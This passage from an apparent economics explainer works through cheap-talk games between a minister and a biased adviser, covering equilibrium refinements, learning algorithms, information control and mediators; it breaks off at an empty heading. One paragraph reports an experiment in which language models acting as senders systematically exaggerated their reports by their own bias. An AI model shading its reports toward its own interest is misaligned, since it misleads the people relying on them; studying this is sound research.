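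The adviser gains from vagueness at some needs. With a bias of 5 million, an honest adviser who was believed would always get 5 million less than they want. In the three-interval equilibrium, an adviser who sees a need of 25 million gets 30 million, which is exactly the adviser's ideal. The adviser does better than with honesty when the need is below 6.7 million, between 20 and 30 million, or between 63.3 and 73.3 million, which together cover about 27 percent of the possible needs. At almost all other needs the adviser does worse, often much worse. An adviser who sees a need of 47 million gets 73.3 million, which is 21.3 million more than the adviser wants.

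### Why the adviser would gain by committing to honesty

Before learning the need, the adviser would therefore like to commit to telling the truth. A minister who knew of the commitment would spend exactly what the barrier needs, and the adviser would lose only b². With b = 0.05, this reduces the loss from 0.0184 to 0.0025. Even with the much larger disagreement of b = 0.3, it reduces the loss from 0.1733 to 0.09. No other reporting rule would be better for the adviser, because honesty leaves the minister with no uncertainty and no rule can remove the b².

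A promise to report truthfully is not enough. If the minister believed the adviser's figures, the adviser would add 5 million to each one, which would reduce the adviser's loss from 0.0025 to zero. Since the minister expects this, the adviser ends up with a loss of 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if the reports were truthful and the minister believed them.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the role of sender and fitted a statistical receiver to the messages each model had sent. The models mostly reported the state plus their own bias. The receiver subtracted the bias, so the models revealed nearly everything and gained nothing from exaggerating. With b = 0.04, the senders' median loss was 0.00164, close to the loss of b² = 0.0016 from honest reporting and far below the equilibrium loss of 0.0148 in the table. The experiment in effect gave the models the commitment that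 the adviser lacks, because the fitted receiver would correct for any regular exaggeration. It therefore doesn't show that the models would have revealed as much to a receiver they could fool.

The minister can also reduce the loss by committing, for example, to let the adviser set the budget. An adviser with a bias of 5 million would overspend by 5 million every time, and the minister's loss would be 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 when the minister decides after hearing the adviser's message. With a bias of 30 million, the minister's loss from handing over the decision would be 0.09, slightly more than the 0.0833 from ignoring the adviser.

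## Which equilibrium is played, and whether learning players reach it

With a bias of 5 million, the game between the minister and the adviser has three equilibria, and the minister's expected loss in the worst is about five times the loss in the best. With a bias of 1 million, there are seven equilibria, and the worst loss is 25 times the best. The closer the two players' interests are, the wider the range of possible equilibrium outcomes. Economists who apply the model usually assume that the equilibrium with the most intervals is played, but nothing in the definition of equilibrium favors it.

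### Why refinements for costly signals do not help

Gordon and colleagues separate three kinds of multiplicity. Equilibria can differ in how the minister would respond to words that the adviser never uses, which an observer would not see. They can also differ in which words the players use for the same intervals. The third difference, which is the one that matters, is in the budget that each need leads to.

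Theorists can rule out some implausible equilibria when signals are costly. Suppose that in some equilibrium of Spence's job market model, no worker takes a certain degree. A theorist can identify which workers could possibly gain by taking it and require employers to believe that anyone who does is one of them. Many equilibria fail this test because, given those beliefs, some worker would take the degree.

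Gordon's *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (2011) explains why such tests have no effect on cheap talk. They restrict what the receiver believes after a message that the sender never uses, but any cheap-talk equilibrium can be rewritten so that the sender uses every message. For example, a babbling adviser can pick words at random from the whole dictionary, so the minister learns nothing from any word and never hears an unexpected one.

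### Claims that the minister would have reason to believe

In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, Farrell (1993) started instead from the fact that people share a language. He supposed that the adviser can always say something new, such as "the need is above 60 million", and that the minister will understand it but must decide whether to believe it. The claim is credible if it is true for exactly those advisers who would do better by being believed than they do in the equilibrium. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no new claim is credible.

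Babbling fails this test when the bias is 5 million. If the adviser claims that the need is above 60 million and the minister believes it, the budget rises from 50 to 80 million. An adviser who sees a need of 60 million wants 65 million, halfway between the two budgets, so the claim benefits only advisers who see a need above 60 million. The other equilibria also fail, because the same calculation gives a credible new claim for each of them.

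| Intervals | Budget when the need is zero | Credible new claim about low needs | Credible new claim about high needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | below 26.7 million | above 60 million |
| 2 | 20 million | below 6.7 million | above 73.3 million |
| 3 | 6.7 million | none | above 75.6 million |

None of the three equilibria is neologism-proof, because an adviser with a very high need always wants more than the average for the top interval. With a bias of 30 million, babbling is the only equilibrium, and it also fails because the claim "above 26.7 million" is credible. Farrell acknowledged that some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium, and Gordon and colleagues note that this is typical of the uniform-quadratic case. In such games, the test cannot help to choose between equilibria.

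These claims are also credible only if nobody expects them. Suppose the minister in the three-interval equilibrium comes to expect the claim "above 75.6 million" whenever it is true. The old top message then covers only needs from 46.7 to 75.6 million, and the minister responds to it with 61.1 million. An adviser who sees a need of 72 million finds that too low and will now make the new claim although it is false.

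### The adviser who would rather be identified

Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a weaker test in 2008, called "no incentive to separate". It requires only that an adviser who sees the lowest possible need does at least as well in the equilibrium as they would if the minister knew the need.

With a bias of 5 million, an adviser who sees a need of zero wants a budget of 5 million. If the minister knew the need, the budget would be zero, which is 5 million too little for the adviser. In the three-interval equilibrium the budget is 6.7 million, only 1.7 million too much, so the adviser prefers it to being identified. Only this equilibrium passes the test, because the adviser would rather be identified than receive 20 million in the two-interval equilibrium or 50 million under babbling.

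The test works for any bias in the uniform-quadratic case. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the minister spends ℓ/2 on it, while the adviser at the bottom wants the minister to spend b. This adviser would rather be identified if ℓ > 4b. In an equilibrium with n intervals, ℓ = 1/n − 2(n − 1)b, so the inequality becomes 2n(n + 1)b < 1, which is also the condition for an equilibrium with n + 1 intervals to exist. The lowest adviser therefore wants to be identified whenever an equilibrium with one more interval exists, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

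Chen and colleagues proved the same for all games that satisfy condition (M). Without condition (M), at least one equilibrium passes, but several may.

The test uses the lowest need because an adviser who wants more money would not gain by faking it if the minister would otherwise know the truth. In the two-interval equilibrium, however, the minister does not otherwise know the truth, and an adviser who sees a need of 4 million would also prefer a budget of zero to one of 20 million. Some advisers who see small needs would therefore claim that the need is exactly zero. The table shows an accurate version of the claim, "below 6.7 million", to which the minister would respond with 3.3 million. In the uniform-quadratic case, a credible claim of this kind exists exactly when the condition of Chen and colleagues fails, so their test in effect keeps Farrell's claims about low needs and drops those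 about high ones.

Theorists justify dropping the high claims by changing the game slightly. They add a few honest players or a small penalty for lying, then shrink the change to zero. Provided that senders with higher needs send higher messages, the equilibria that remain in the limit are those that satisfy the condition.

Gordon points out that the test is hard to extend to an adviser whose bias changes direction. For example, an adviser who dislikes extreme budgets may want more than the minister when the need is very low but less when it is very high. Either the lowest or the highest need could then be the one that nobody wants to fake, and in some games, every equilibrium leaves an adviser at one of these extremes who would rather be identified.

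### Words in a common order

Gordon and colleagues assume that the players agree on an order of the messages and both know that they will follow it. The adviser never sends a lower message for a greater need, and the minister never answers a higher message with a smaller budget. This excludes codes that break the order, but every equilibrium outcome remains possible because players can always express an interval equilibrium in ordered messages.

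A small game shows why this helps. The need is low or high with equal probability, the minister chooses a low or a high budget, and both players get 2 if the budget fits the need and 0 if it doesn't. The adviser can say "low" or "high". An honest adviser gets 2 if the minister takes the words in their usual sense, 1 on average if the minister ignores them, and 0 if the minister reads them backwards. An adviser who always says "high" gets 1 on average in every case, so neither plan is always better. If the minister cannot read the words backwards, honesty never gives less than the constant message and sometimes gives more, so it weakly dominates. An adviser who discards weakly dominated plans then sends informative messages.

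The flood barrier takes many rounds of the same reasoning. Suppose the bias is 5 million and there are three messages.

1. The top message covers all needs from some point up to 100 million, wherever that point is, so the minister should never answer it with less than 50 million. Likewise, the minister should never answer the bottom message with more than 50 million.
2. An adviser who sees a need below 20 million wants less than 25 million. This is closer to zero than to 50 million, so the adviser should never send the top message. By similar reasoning, an adviser who sees a need above 70 million should never send the bottom one.
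3. The minister can therefore raise the smallest sensible answer to the top message to 60 million, and lower the largest sensible answer to the bottom message to 35 million.

Each round narrows the range of sensible thresholds and budgets, and the thresholds converge to those of the three-interval equilibrium, 13.3 and 46.7 million. With more than three messages, the adviser uses only the top three. If there are only two messages, the players end at the two-interval equilibrium.

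The ordering matters most for unused messages. If the adviser babbles by always sending the middle message, the minister must assume that the bottom message, if it ever came, would come from an adviser who sees a need of zero. The minister would respond by granting nothing, which that adviser would prefer to 50 million. The ordering thus lets the lowest adviser identify themselves, which is why this argument selects the same equilibrium as the condition of Chen and colleagues.

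Gordon and colleagues note that repeatedly deleting weakly dominated plans predicts behaviour badly in some well-known games, such as the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or let a pot of money grow. They also note that, in general, the order of deletion can affect the result. They prove that it does not do so here for a somewhat modified notion of dominance, and conjecture that something similar holds for the ordinary one.

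### The assumption of a shared language

All three arguments add an assumption to Crawford and Sobel's model. Farrell assumes that players understand sentences nobody has used in the game before. Chen and colleagues' test assumes that the lowest adviser has some way to be recognised. Gordon and colleagues assume only that messages have an order, which is a much weaker assumption than that each message has a fixed meaning, but a minister who treats "more" as noise violates even this. The arguments explain why people who already attach some meaning to each other's words would communicate as much as their interests allow, but not how words come to have a meaning.

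This assumption is mild for a minister and an adviser who grew up speaking the same language, but less suitable for players who start with no common code, such as two algorithms that learn from scratch.

Some selection arguments do not require the players to have agreed on a code. *Equilibrium selection through forward induction in cheap talk games* (Antić and Persico, 2023) adds an earlier stage in which each player can pay to change their own preferences. It uses forward induction, in which a player treats an opponent's earlier choices as deliberate and infers from them what the opponent plans to do. If both players prefer the same equilibrium before the adviser learns the need, the refinement selects it. The original game is the limiting case in which changing one's preferences becomes too expensive. Francesc Dilmé reached a similar conclusion by requiring an equilibrium to survive every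 small change in payoffs. As Gordon and colleagues point out, neither argument determines which words the players use. Both also require the players to reason very carefully about situations that will never arise.

### Replying to the other player's last move

Players may also reach an equilibrium without calculating it. Suppose the minister and the adviser play repeatedly, with a new need each time, and each chooses the best reply to what the other did last time. They calculate their own payoffs correctly but wrongly assume that the other's behaviour will not change.

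If the adviser has a bias of 5 million and starts with thresholds at 25 and 75 million, the minister replies with budgets of 12.5, 50 and 87.5 million. The adviser's best reply to these budgets moves the thresholds to 26.3 and 63.8 million, and the next round moves them to 24.1 and 58.4 million. After ten rounds, both are about 1.1 million above their equilibrium values of 13.3 and 46.7 million. Gordon and colleagues prove that with at least three messages, this process reaches the three-interval equilibrium from any starting point that respects the order of the messages.

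Gordon had earlier asked what happens when players start near an equilibrium, which he calls iteratively stable if repeated best replies lead back to it. With two intervals, suppose the adviser begins to use an extra word when the need is almost zero, and the minister answers it with almost nothing. An adviser who sees any need below 5 million prefers that to 20 million, so the word spreads to those needs. In the next round it covers needs up to 7.5 million, and the players drift to the three-interval equilibrium. There, an extra word drops out of use, because even an adviser who sees a need of zero prefers 6.7 million to nothing.

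The three-interval equilibrium fails Farrell's test because of the claim about high needs, but that claim does not permanently displace it here. Suppose the adviser starts to say "above 75.6 million", which makes four intervals. In each round of replies, the thresholds fall or stay where they are, and the lowest interval shrinks until it disappears in the eleventh round. Three intervals remain, and the players return to the old thresholds, but each remaining word now stands for a lower range of needs than before.

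The process can remove intervals but can't add them, so players who start with only two messages will never discover a third unless someone makes a mistake or experiments. Babbling with randomly chosen messages also persists if nobody deviates from it.

Best replies do not always lead to the most informative equilibrium either. Gordon finds that when the adviser always wants more than the minister, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, apart from exceptional cases, and it has the maximum number of intervals. When the adviser dislikes extremes, the stable equilibrium may have one interval fewer than the maximum, and always does if the game is symmetric around the middle of the scale.

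Evolutionary models, in which more successful strategies spread through a population, give mixed results. According to *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), Andreas Blume, Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel found in 1993 that the most informative equilibrium, when it exists, is the evolutionarily stable outcome of the Crawford-Sobel game. But *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) cites work by Christina Pawlowitsch in which a population gets stuck with a poor language even though everyone's interests agree.

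### Two algorithms that learn from their payoffs

A player who makes best replies must still know the other player's last strategy, the prior and the payoffs. Condorelli and Furlan gave none of this information to their players, two reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust their behaviour based on the rewards they receive. The algorithms played the game with each other up to 10 million times.

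Condorelli and Furlan used six equally likely states to keep the learning problem finite. In budget terms, these are needs of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 million. The sender had six messages, and the receiver could choose any multiple of 10 million. The sender's algorithm estimated the payoff from each message in each state, and the receiver's estimated the payoff from each action after each message. After every round, each algorithm moved the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it had just received. Both usually chose the option with the highest estimate and tried others less and less often. These estimates were their only record of past rounds, so the algorithms could not reward or punish each other. Condorelli and Furlan interpret the results as describing a large population of anonymous players. They ran the game 1,000 times for each of 101 biases from 0 to 0.5.

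In the main version, behaviour settled in every run, usually within a million rounds. Most runs ended at an equilibrium. The exceptions occurred mainly near the biases at which honest reporting stops being an equilibrium or babbling becomes the only equilibrium, where the average gain from switching to a best reply was at most about 0.00085.

The sender nearly always grouped neighbouring states together, as the theory predicts. An interval equilibrium divides the six states into such groups. When the bias is between 10 and 15 million, the most informative equilibrium has groups of one, two and three states. The sender reports whether the need is 0, is 20 or 40 million, or is at least 60 million, and the receiver spends 0, 30 or 80 million. The most informative grouping is two and four states for a bias between 15 and 20 million, and one and five for a bias between 20 and 30 million. Above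 30 million, only the babbling equilibrium remains.

For biases between 10 and 30 million, the algorithms reached either the best or the second-best equilibrium. They tended to reach the second-best when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. This agrees well with the prediction, although the coarse scale makes the prediction easier to satisfy. There are only two interval equilibria between 20 and 30 million, so the result is stronger evidence at the lower end of the range, where there are four.

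When the bias is below 10 million, honest reporting of all six states is an equilibrium, as it is in Wolitzky's four-state example with a small bias. But the algorithms reported all six states only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of around 5 million, they already reported only the groups of one, two and three states. The most informative equilibrium therefore predicts the algorithms' behavior well only when fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

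Condorelli and Furlan then varied the design:

- They tried 25 combinations of learning speed and rate of decline in experimentation. More experimentation brought play closer to the best equilibrium, and intermediate learning speeds worked best for reaching any equilibrium.
- With only three messages, the players tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. With nine, the sender learned to avoid the superfluous ones.
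- Three or nine states, 9 or 21 actions, and losses that grew with the absolute error or its fourth power all left the main conclusions in place, though nine states made the results noisier.
- When lower states were more likely than higher ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than it would have done under babbling, and the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver had several equally good actions to choose from.

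Simulated learners who knew neither the prior nor each other's payoffs divided the states into intervals at roughly the points where fully rational players would. Earlier machine-learning studies had mostly found that communication failed when the players' interests conflicted. The simulations show that players can lack nearly all of the reasoning the theorem assumes and still behave as it predicts, provided they keep adjusting to payoffs. The simulated learners are a poor model of people in one respect, since human subjects typically reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

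### An adviser that never stops experimenting

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen obtained a very different result by changing which player learns. Their sender is a similar algorithm, but their receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and makes the best reply to it, without trying to influence what the sender learns. Hosts on a rental platform could fit this description if they work out how its price suggestions behave faster than the platform updates them. The sender also keeps a small, permanent rate of random experimentation, whereas experimentation fades away in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations.

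When the players' interests were identical and there were 21 states, the algorithm achieved at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication in all 1,000 runs that began with babbling. Runs that began with full honesty did slightly better, but none stayed fully honest. Because any message might be an experiment, the receiver responded a little cautiously, and the sender learned to exaggerate to compensate.

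Calvano and colleagues prove that when the bias is large enough to rule out honest reporting and the algorithm experiments little enough, it has zero probability of settling at any equilibrium, and its strategy keeps changing forever. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one or a few stable messages for high states. Below a cut-off, its messages nearly revealed the exact state, but their meanings kept shifting. In each state, the sender learned to use the message that belonged to a slightly higher state, the receiver lowered its response to that message, and the meanings shifted again.

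The intervals do not hold partly because an adviser can start to use on purpose a word that was first used by accident. With a bias of 10 million, the best equilibrium in the standard example has budgets of 15 and 65 million. If the adviser uses some other word only when experimenting at random, the word contains no information about the need, and the minister responds with 50 million. An adviser who sees a need between 22.5 and 47.5 million prefers that to either of the other budgets, and so starts using the word deliberately. In Gordon's process, by contrast, the players take an unused low word as a sign of a very low need, so no adviser wants to use it.

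A little shared language did not restore the intervals in simulations by Calvano and colleagues. They added some receivers who take messages literally, or a small penalty for departing from the literal message. The words settled on their natural meanings, but the same patterns of learning reappeared. Permanent experimentation and the receiver's speed may therefore matter more than the lack of a common code, though neither set of simulations separates these factors.

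Both players did better on average in the cycles than in the best equilibrium. The sender's exaggerations kept changing, but the receiver corrected for each one as soon as it appeared, and so still learned most of the information about low states. This advantage probably depends on how quickly the receiver adapts. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver lagged behind the sender, messages would become less informative and play might even end in babbling.

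## What the result assumes about who knows what

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser knows the need exactly, the minister knows only its prior distribution, and both know the bias. The adviser sends one message, which arrives unchanged. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions while keeping both players fully rational, and the effects differ greatly in size. With a bias of 5 million, withholding detail from the adviser can cut the minister's expected loss by about 95 percent, while the best possible mediator cuts it by less than 1 percent.

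### Advisers who know less

With a bias of 5 million, three equal intervals are not an equilibrium, because an adviser who sees a need just below a threshold would exaggerate. This changes if the engineers tell the adviser only which third of the scale contains the need. An adviser who learns that it is in the lowest third expects a need of 16.7 million and wants 21.7 million, which is far closer to 16.7 million than to 50 million. Some of these advisers would exaggerate if they knew the exact need, but they can't tell which of them would, so they all report honestly.

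The same reasoning works for any two neighbouring intervals. The minister's budgets for them differ by half their combined length, and the adviser wants b more than the budget for their own interval. Honesty is best for the adviser if b is at most half the difference between the budgets, so the combined length must be at least 4b. When the adviser knows the exact need, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. Here the intervals can be equal, and with a bias of 5 million there can be ten of them, each 10 million long. The minister's expected loss falls from 0.0159 to 0.0008, which is also less than the 0.0025 the minister would lose by letting a fully informed adviser set the budget.

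Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, established that a receiver gets the best information when the sender's own information is imperfect. Wouter Dessein found that a principal does better by delegating to a perfectly informed expert than by communicating with one when their preferences are close. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, later showed that this ranking reverses if the principal can limit the precision of the expert's information, even without seeing what the expert learns.

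The method fails when the bias is above 25 million, because two intervals would then need a combined length of more than 100 million. The gain is large just below that point. With a bias of 24 million, a fully informed adviser reduces the minister's loss from 0.0833 to only 0.0784, while an adviser who knows only whether the need is above 50 million reduces it to 0.0208.

The minister can do better still by letting the adviser learn in stages. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, Ivanov (2015) considers a series of yes-or-no tests whose results only the adviser sees. In one example, the bias is 21.4 million, and the first test shows whether the need is above 85.7 million. If the adviser reports that it is, the minister spends 92.9 million. If the adviser reports that it isn't, a second test shows whether the need is above 42.9 million. The minister then spends 64.3 million if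 the adviser reports that it is and 21.4 million otherwise.

An adviser who sees a "yes" in the first test reports it, because no other report leads to a larger budget. An adviser who sees a "no" also reports it. The need is then 42.9 million on average, so this adviser wants about 64.3 million, less than the 92.9 million that claiming a "yes" would bring. Lying would also lose any information the second test could add. The adviser's expected loss is 0.061 from honesty and 0.143 from lying. In the second test, an adviser who sees a "yes" wants 85.7 million and reports honestly to get the larger of the two remaining budgets. One who sees a "no" wants 42.9 million, which is halfway between the two budgets, and so has no reason to lie. The minister's loss is 0.0133, compared with 0.0208 for the best single test and 0.0668 for a fully informed adviser.

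With enough tests, each at a slightly lower level than the one before, the minister can learn any need above 4b as precisely as desired. Below 4b, the minister learns only whether the need is above or below 2b. For a bias of 5 million, the remaining uncertainty is therefore about needs under 20 million, and the expected loss approaches 0.0002. In the standard example, by contrast, high messages are the vague ones. Here the minister can learn high needs in such detail because no larger budget is on offer by the time the adviser knows that the need is high.

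The minister does not have to promise to run the tests as planned, because the adviser can respond to any change by babbling from then on. But the adviser must learn nothing beyond the test results, and the tests must be cheap. Ivanov notes that if each test has a fixed cost, a single study with several cut-offs may be better. *Dynamic cheap talk with static informational control* argues that Ivanov's procedures require too much control over the adviser's information during the conversation. It shows that in the standard example, full revelation is possible when the bias is small enough, even if the receiver controls only the first-period signal.

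### Advisers who pay for their information

A sender may also have a reason to stay partly ignorant. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender who starts out knowing no more than the receiver and secretly buys information. The sender can divide the possible states into groups in any way and learns which group contains the true state. Less detailed information always costs less.

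In this model, the sender passes on everything they learn, however much the players' interests differ. If the adviser sent the same message after two findings that the study distinguished, a cheaper study that did not distinguish them would have led to the same budgets, so the adviser would have commissioned that one. This argument requires that the minister cannot see which study the adviser ordered. Otherwise, ordering a cheaper one could change how the minister interpreted the messages.

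The bias now limits what the adviser chooses to learn, and the thresholds depend on the cost of the study. In Pei's version of the standard example, a study that divides the scale into intervals costs c times one minus the sum of their cubed lengths. This cost is proportional to how much the study would reduce a decision maker's expected squared error, and equals that reduction when c is 1/12. At the adviser's best thresholds, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b/(1 − 12c), instead of 4b as in the earlier rule. When c is 0.02 and the bias is 5 million, the difference is 26.3 million instead of 20 million.

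When c is above 1/12, the difference is negative, so higher intervals are shorter. With c = 0.15 and a bias of 5 million, there is an equilibrium with a threshold at 62.5 million and budgets of 31.25 and 81.25 million. Although an adviser who knew that the need was exactly 62.5 million would strongly prefer the larger budget, the adviser does not order a study with a lower threshold, because it would make the two intervals more equal and the study would cost more.

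Pei shows that intervals of decreasing length are possible when c is between (1 + 4b)/12 and 1/6. At these costs, the adviser pays more for the study than it would be worth to someone making the decision alone. The adviser still buys it because the minister expects an informed report. So an adviser who skipped the study would have to choose between 31.25 and 81.25 million without knowing which was closer to the need. In this example the adviser would be better off in the babbling equilibrium.

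### Advisers whose bias is unknown

The minister may not know how far the adviser's interests differ from their own. Blume and colleagues describe a 2003 paper by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken that models this uncertainty about the sender's bias. In some of the model's equilibria, a sender whose interests match the receiver's can reveal sufficiently low states exactly.

Suppose, for example, there is a one in four chance that the adviser wants as much money as possible, and otherwise the adviser wants exactly what the minister wants. In equilibrium, the second kind of adviser reports the exact need if it is below 66.7 million and says "high" if it is larger. The money-seeker always says "high", and the minister responds to that message by granting 66.7 million.

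The minister's reply is correct because "high" is equally likely to come from the money-seeker, in which case the need averages 50 million, or from the aligned adviser, in which case it averages 83.3 million. The overall average is therefore 66.7 million. Neither adviser wants to deviate, since the money-seeker already gets the largest available budget, and so does the aligned adviser when the need is above 66.7 million.

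The minister's expected loss is 0.037, compared with 0.0833 if the adviser were certainly a money-seeker. Below the threshold, the adviser's messages no longer group needs into intervals, and the budget does not jump at the threshold. Crawford and Sobel's proof relied on a gap between the two players' ideal budgets, but here one kind of adviser has the same ideal budget as the minister. Low figures remain reliable because the money-seeker never wants a small budget. An adviser with a bias of only 5 million would make them unreliable, since at a need of 10 million that adviser would say "fifteen" instead of "high".

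### Ministers with information of their own

*Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) summarizes several papers which find that a sender typically transmits coarser information when the receiver's own information is more accurate. This is surprising, because one would expect a minister with independent evidence to be harder to mislead and therefore to learn more.

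Suppose the barrier needs either nothing or 100 million, with equal probability, and the adviser has a study that is right 80 percent of the time. A minister who has no other information and believes the adviser spends 20 million after "low" and 80 million after "high". If the adviser has a bias of 28 million and the study points to a low need, the adviser wants the minister to spend 48 million. That is slightly closer to 20 million than to 80 million, so the adviser is honest.

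Suppose the minister also has a private source that is right 70 percent of the time. The adviser's study points to a low need, but the adviser doesn't know what the minister's source indicates. If it also indicates a low need, the minister spends 9.7 million after "low" and 63.2 million after "high". If it indicates a high need, the budgets are 36.8 and 90.3 million. In both cases the message changes the budget by 53.5 million instead of 60 million, because the minister gives some weight to the other source. Lying now puts the budget 25.5 million above the adviser's ideal, while honesty leaves it 28 million below, so the adviser lies. Babbling is then the only equilibrium. The minister's expected loss is 0.16 without the private source and 0.21 with it, so the extra information makes the minister worse off.

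The minister's private source protects a dishonest adviser from some of the consequences of exaggerating, because it partly corrects the exaggeration. A very good source more than makes up for the help the minister loses from the adviser, but a mediocre one may not.

In this example, a minister whose source is as accurate as the adviser's can still learn from an adviser with a bias of up to 22 million. *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* finds that, in a model with discrete states, even an arbitrarily small bias rules out all communication when the receiver is as well informed as the sender. The receiver's information hinders communication in both models, but to different degrees.

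### Messages that go astray

Blume and colleagues credit Roger Myerson with an example in which an unreliable channel helps. A sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in only one of two possible states. The receiver learns the state if the pigeon arrives, but otherwise can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This uncertainty makes communication possible where a reliable message would have failed.

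Blume and colleagues add this kind of error to the standard example. With a small probability, the minister hears a word chosen at random from the dictionary instead of the adviser's word, and cannot tell when this happens. The minister knows how often errors occur and allows for them, so no one misunderstands how the channel works.

Suppose the bias is 10 million. Without errors, the best equilibrium has one threshold, at 30 million, and the minister's loss is 0.0308. With an error in one message out of 126, there is an equilibrium with thresholds at 4 and 32 million. The adviser uses one word for needs between 4 and 32 million, another for needs above 32 million, and all the other words in the dictionary for needs below 4 million, so an error almost always produces a word for needs below 4 million.

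A minister who hears that the need is below 4 million has to consider that the report may be an error and the need could be anything. An error is unlikely, but so is a need below 4 million, so the average need given this report is 10 million rather than 2 million. An adviser who sees a need of zero wants exactly 10 million and is happy to report it. The other two budgets are 18 and 66 million, and the minister's loss falls to 0.0300.

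Blume and colleagues divide this change into three parts. If the adviser used the new thresholds and there were no errors, the loss would be 0.0280. Losing information to errors adds about 0.0004. The loss rises by a further 0.0015 because the minister cannot tell errors from real messages.

Errors can also remove the limit on the number of intervals. The limit exists because the adviser's ideal budget is always above the minister's. Errors raise the budget the minister chooses after a low message, which can close the gap. With a bias of 5 million, an error rate of 5.8 percent is enough for an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals. If the rate is above 10 percent, the adviser can use a separate word for every need below some point and get their ideal budget each time the word arrives. Even then, the minister never knows the need for certain.

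### Conversations with an uncertain end

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that the players can create a similar uncertainty without a faulty channel by talking to each other for longer. Blume and colleagues describe how this works, as does *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009).

For a bias of 10 million, their construction begins with the adviser reporting whether the need is above or below 20 million. At the same time, each player names a random number, and the two numbers together determine the outcome of a lottery whose odds neither player can change alone. If the need is below 20 million, the minister spends 10 million. If it is above, the lottery ends the conversation with probability 4/9, and the minister spends 60 million. Otherwise the adviser also says whether the need is above 40 million, and the minister spends 70 million if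 it is and 30 million if it is not.

An adviser who sees a need of exactly 20 million wants 30 million. Reporting "below" gives 10 million, which is 20 million too little. Reporting "above" gives 30 million if the conversation continues, but 60 million if it ends. The expected squared error is 0.04 either way, so the adviser is indifferent. An adviser who sees a lower need reports honestly because of the risk of getting 60 million. The minister's loss is again 0.0300.

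### The least a minister can lose

The two methods give the same loss because both reach a limit that Goltsman and colleagues derived for mediators. A mediator is a neutral person who hears the adviser's report in private and recommends a budget that the minister is free to reject. A suitable mediator could achieve anything the two players could achieve by talking to each other for any number of rounds.

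Let L be the minister's expected loss and D(t) the adviser's expected loss when the need is t. Three facts determine L.

- An adviser can always copy the report of an adviser with a slightly different need. In equilibrium, D(t) therefore changes at the same rate as it would if the report stayed fixed, which is 2(t + b − ā(t)), where ā(t) is the average budget at need t.
- The minister spends the average need behind each recommendation. The average budget is therefore 1/2, and L equals 1/3 minus the average of the need multiplied by the budget.
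- The adviser's average loss is L + b², as in the standard example.

Adding up the changes in D(t) from zero, averaging over all needs and substituting the other two facts gives

L = (b(1 − b) + D(0)) / 3.

D(0) cannot be negative, so the minister's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3. The minister reaches this bound only if an adviser who sees a need of zero always gets exactly their ideal budget, b. With a bias of 10 million the bound is 0.0300, and this adviser gets 10 million in both equilibria.

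The formula also shows how close ordinary messages come to the best possible result. In the three-interval equilibrium for a bias of 5 million, the adviser at zero gets 6.7 million instead of 5 million. D(0) is only 0.0003, and the minister's loss of 0.0159 is within 1 percent of the bound. When the bias is 12.5 million, the lowest budget in the best equilibrium equals the bias, so no mediator can improve on that equilibrium. The same is true at every bias of the form 1/(2N²), where N is a whole number above one. Blume and colleagues find that at all other biases below 1/2, some small amount of noise helps.

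With a bias of 30 million, the bound is 0.07, compared with a loss of 0.0833 from babbling. The best mediator recommends 30 million if the adviser reports a need below 13.3 million. If the adviser reports a larger need, the mediator recommends 56.7 million with a probability of 86.5 percent and 30 million otherwise. The mediator recommends 30 million in a quarter of all cases, and the average need in those cases is exactly 30 million, so the minister follows the recommendation. At a need of 13.3 million, the adviser wants 43.3 million, which is halfway between the two budgets, so the adviser is indifferent between them and a threshold can exist there, although direct talk allows none at this bias.

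The mediator helps by randomly recommending 30 million. A mediator who only passed on messages or left things out would add nothing, because the adviser could do that directly.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that a conversation with a fixed maximum length matches the best mediator only if b is at most 1/8. To match it, an adviser who sees a need of zero would always have to get a budget of b. Without a mediator, the advisers who get that budget must be exactly those with needs from zero to 2b, so that their average need is b. With a bias of 30 million, an adviser who sees a need just under 60 million would get 30 million but want almost 90 million. They would lie, because claiming a higher need would get them between 60 and 80 million. Conversation can still help somewhat, since Krishna and Morgan found another equilibrium that improves on babbling for biases up to about 35 million. Goltsman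 and colleagues leave open whether that equilibrium is the best possible and whether a conversation without a fixed limit could match the mediator.

If the bias b is above 1/2, communication is useless even if an arbitrator can impose the decision. For smaller biases, the best arbitration rule lets the adviser choose any budget up to 1 − b. With a bias of 30 million, a cap of 70 million reduces the minister's loss to 0.054.

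The table gives the minister's expected loss for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, fully informed adviser | 0.0159 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Best mediator, fully informed adviser | 0.0158 | 0.0300 | 0.0700 |
| Adviser chooses, with a binding cap | 0.0023 | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |
| One message, adviser knows only an interval | 0.0008 | 0.0033 | 0.0833 |
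| Falling tests, no limit on their number | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, the adviser's exact knowledge causes most of the loss, and better ways of communicating recover almost none of it. When the bias is 30 million, limiting the adviser's knowledge no longer helps, but noise, a longer conversation, a mediator and a binding cap all still help.

### More than one budget, or more than one adviser

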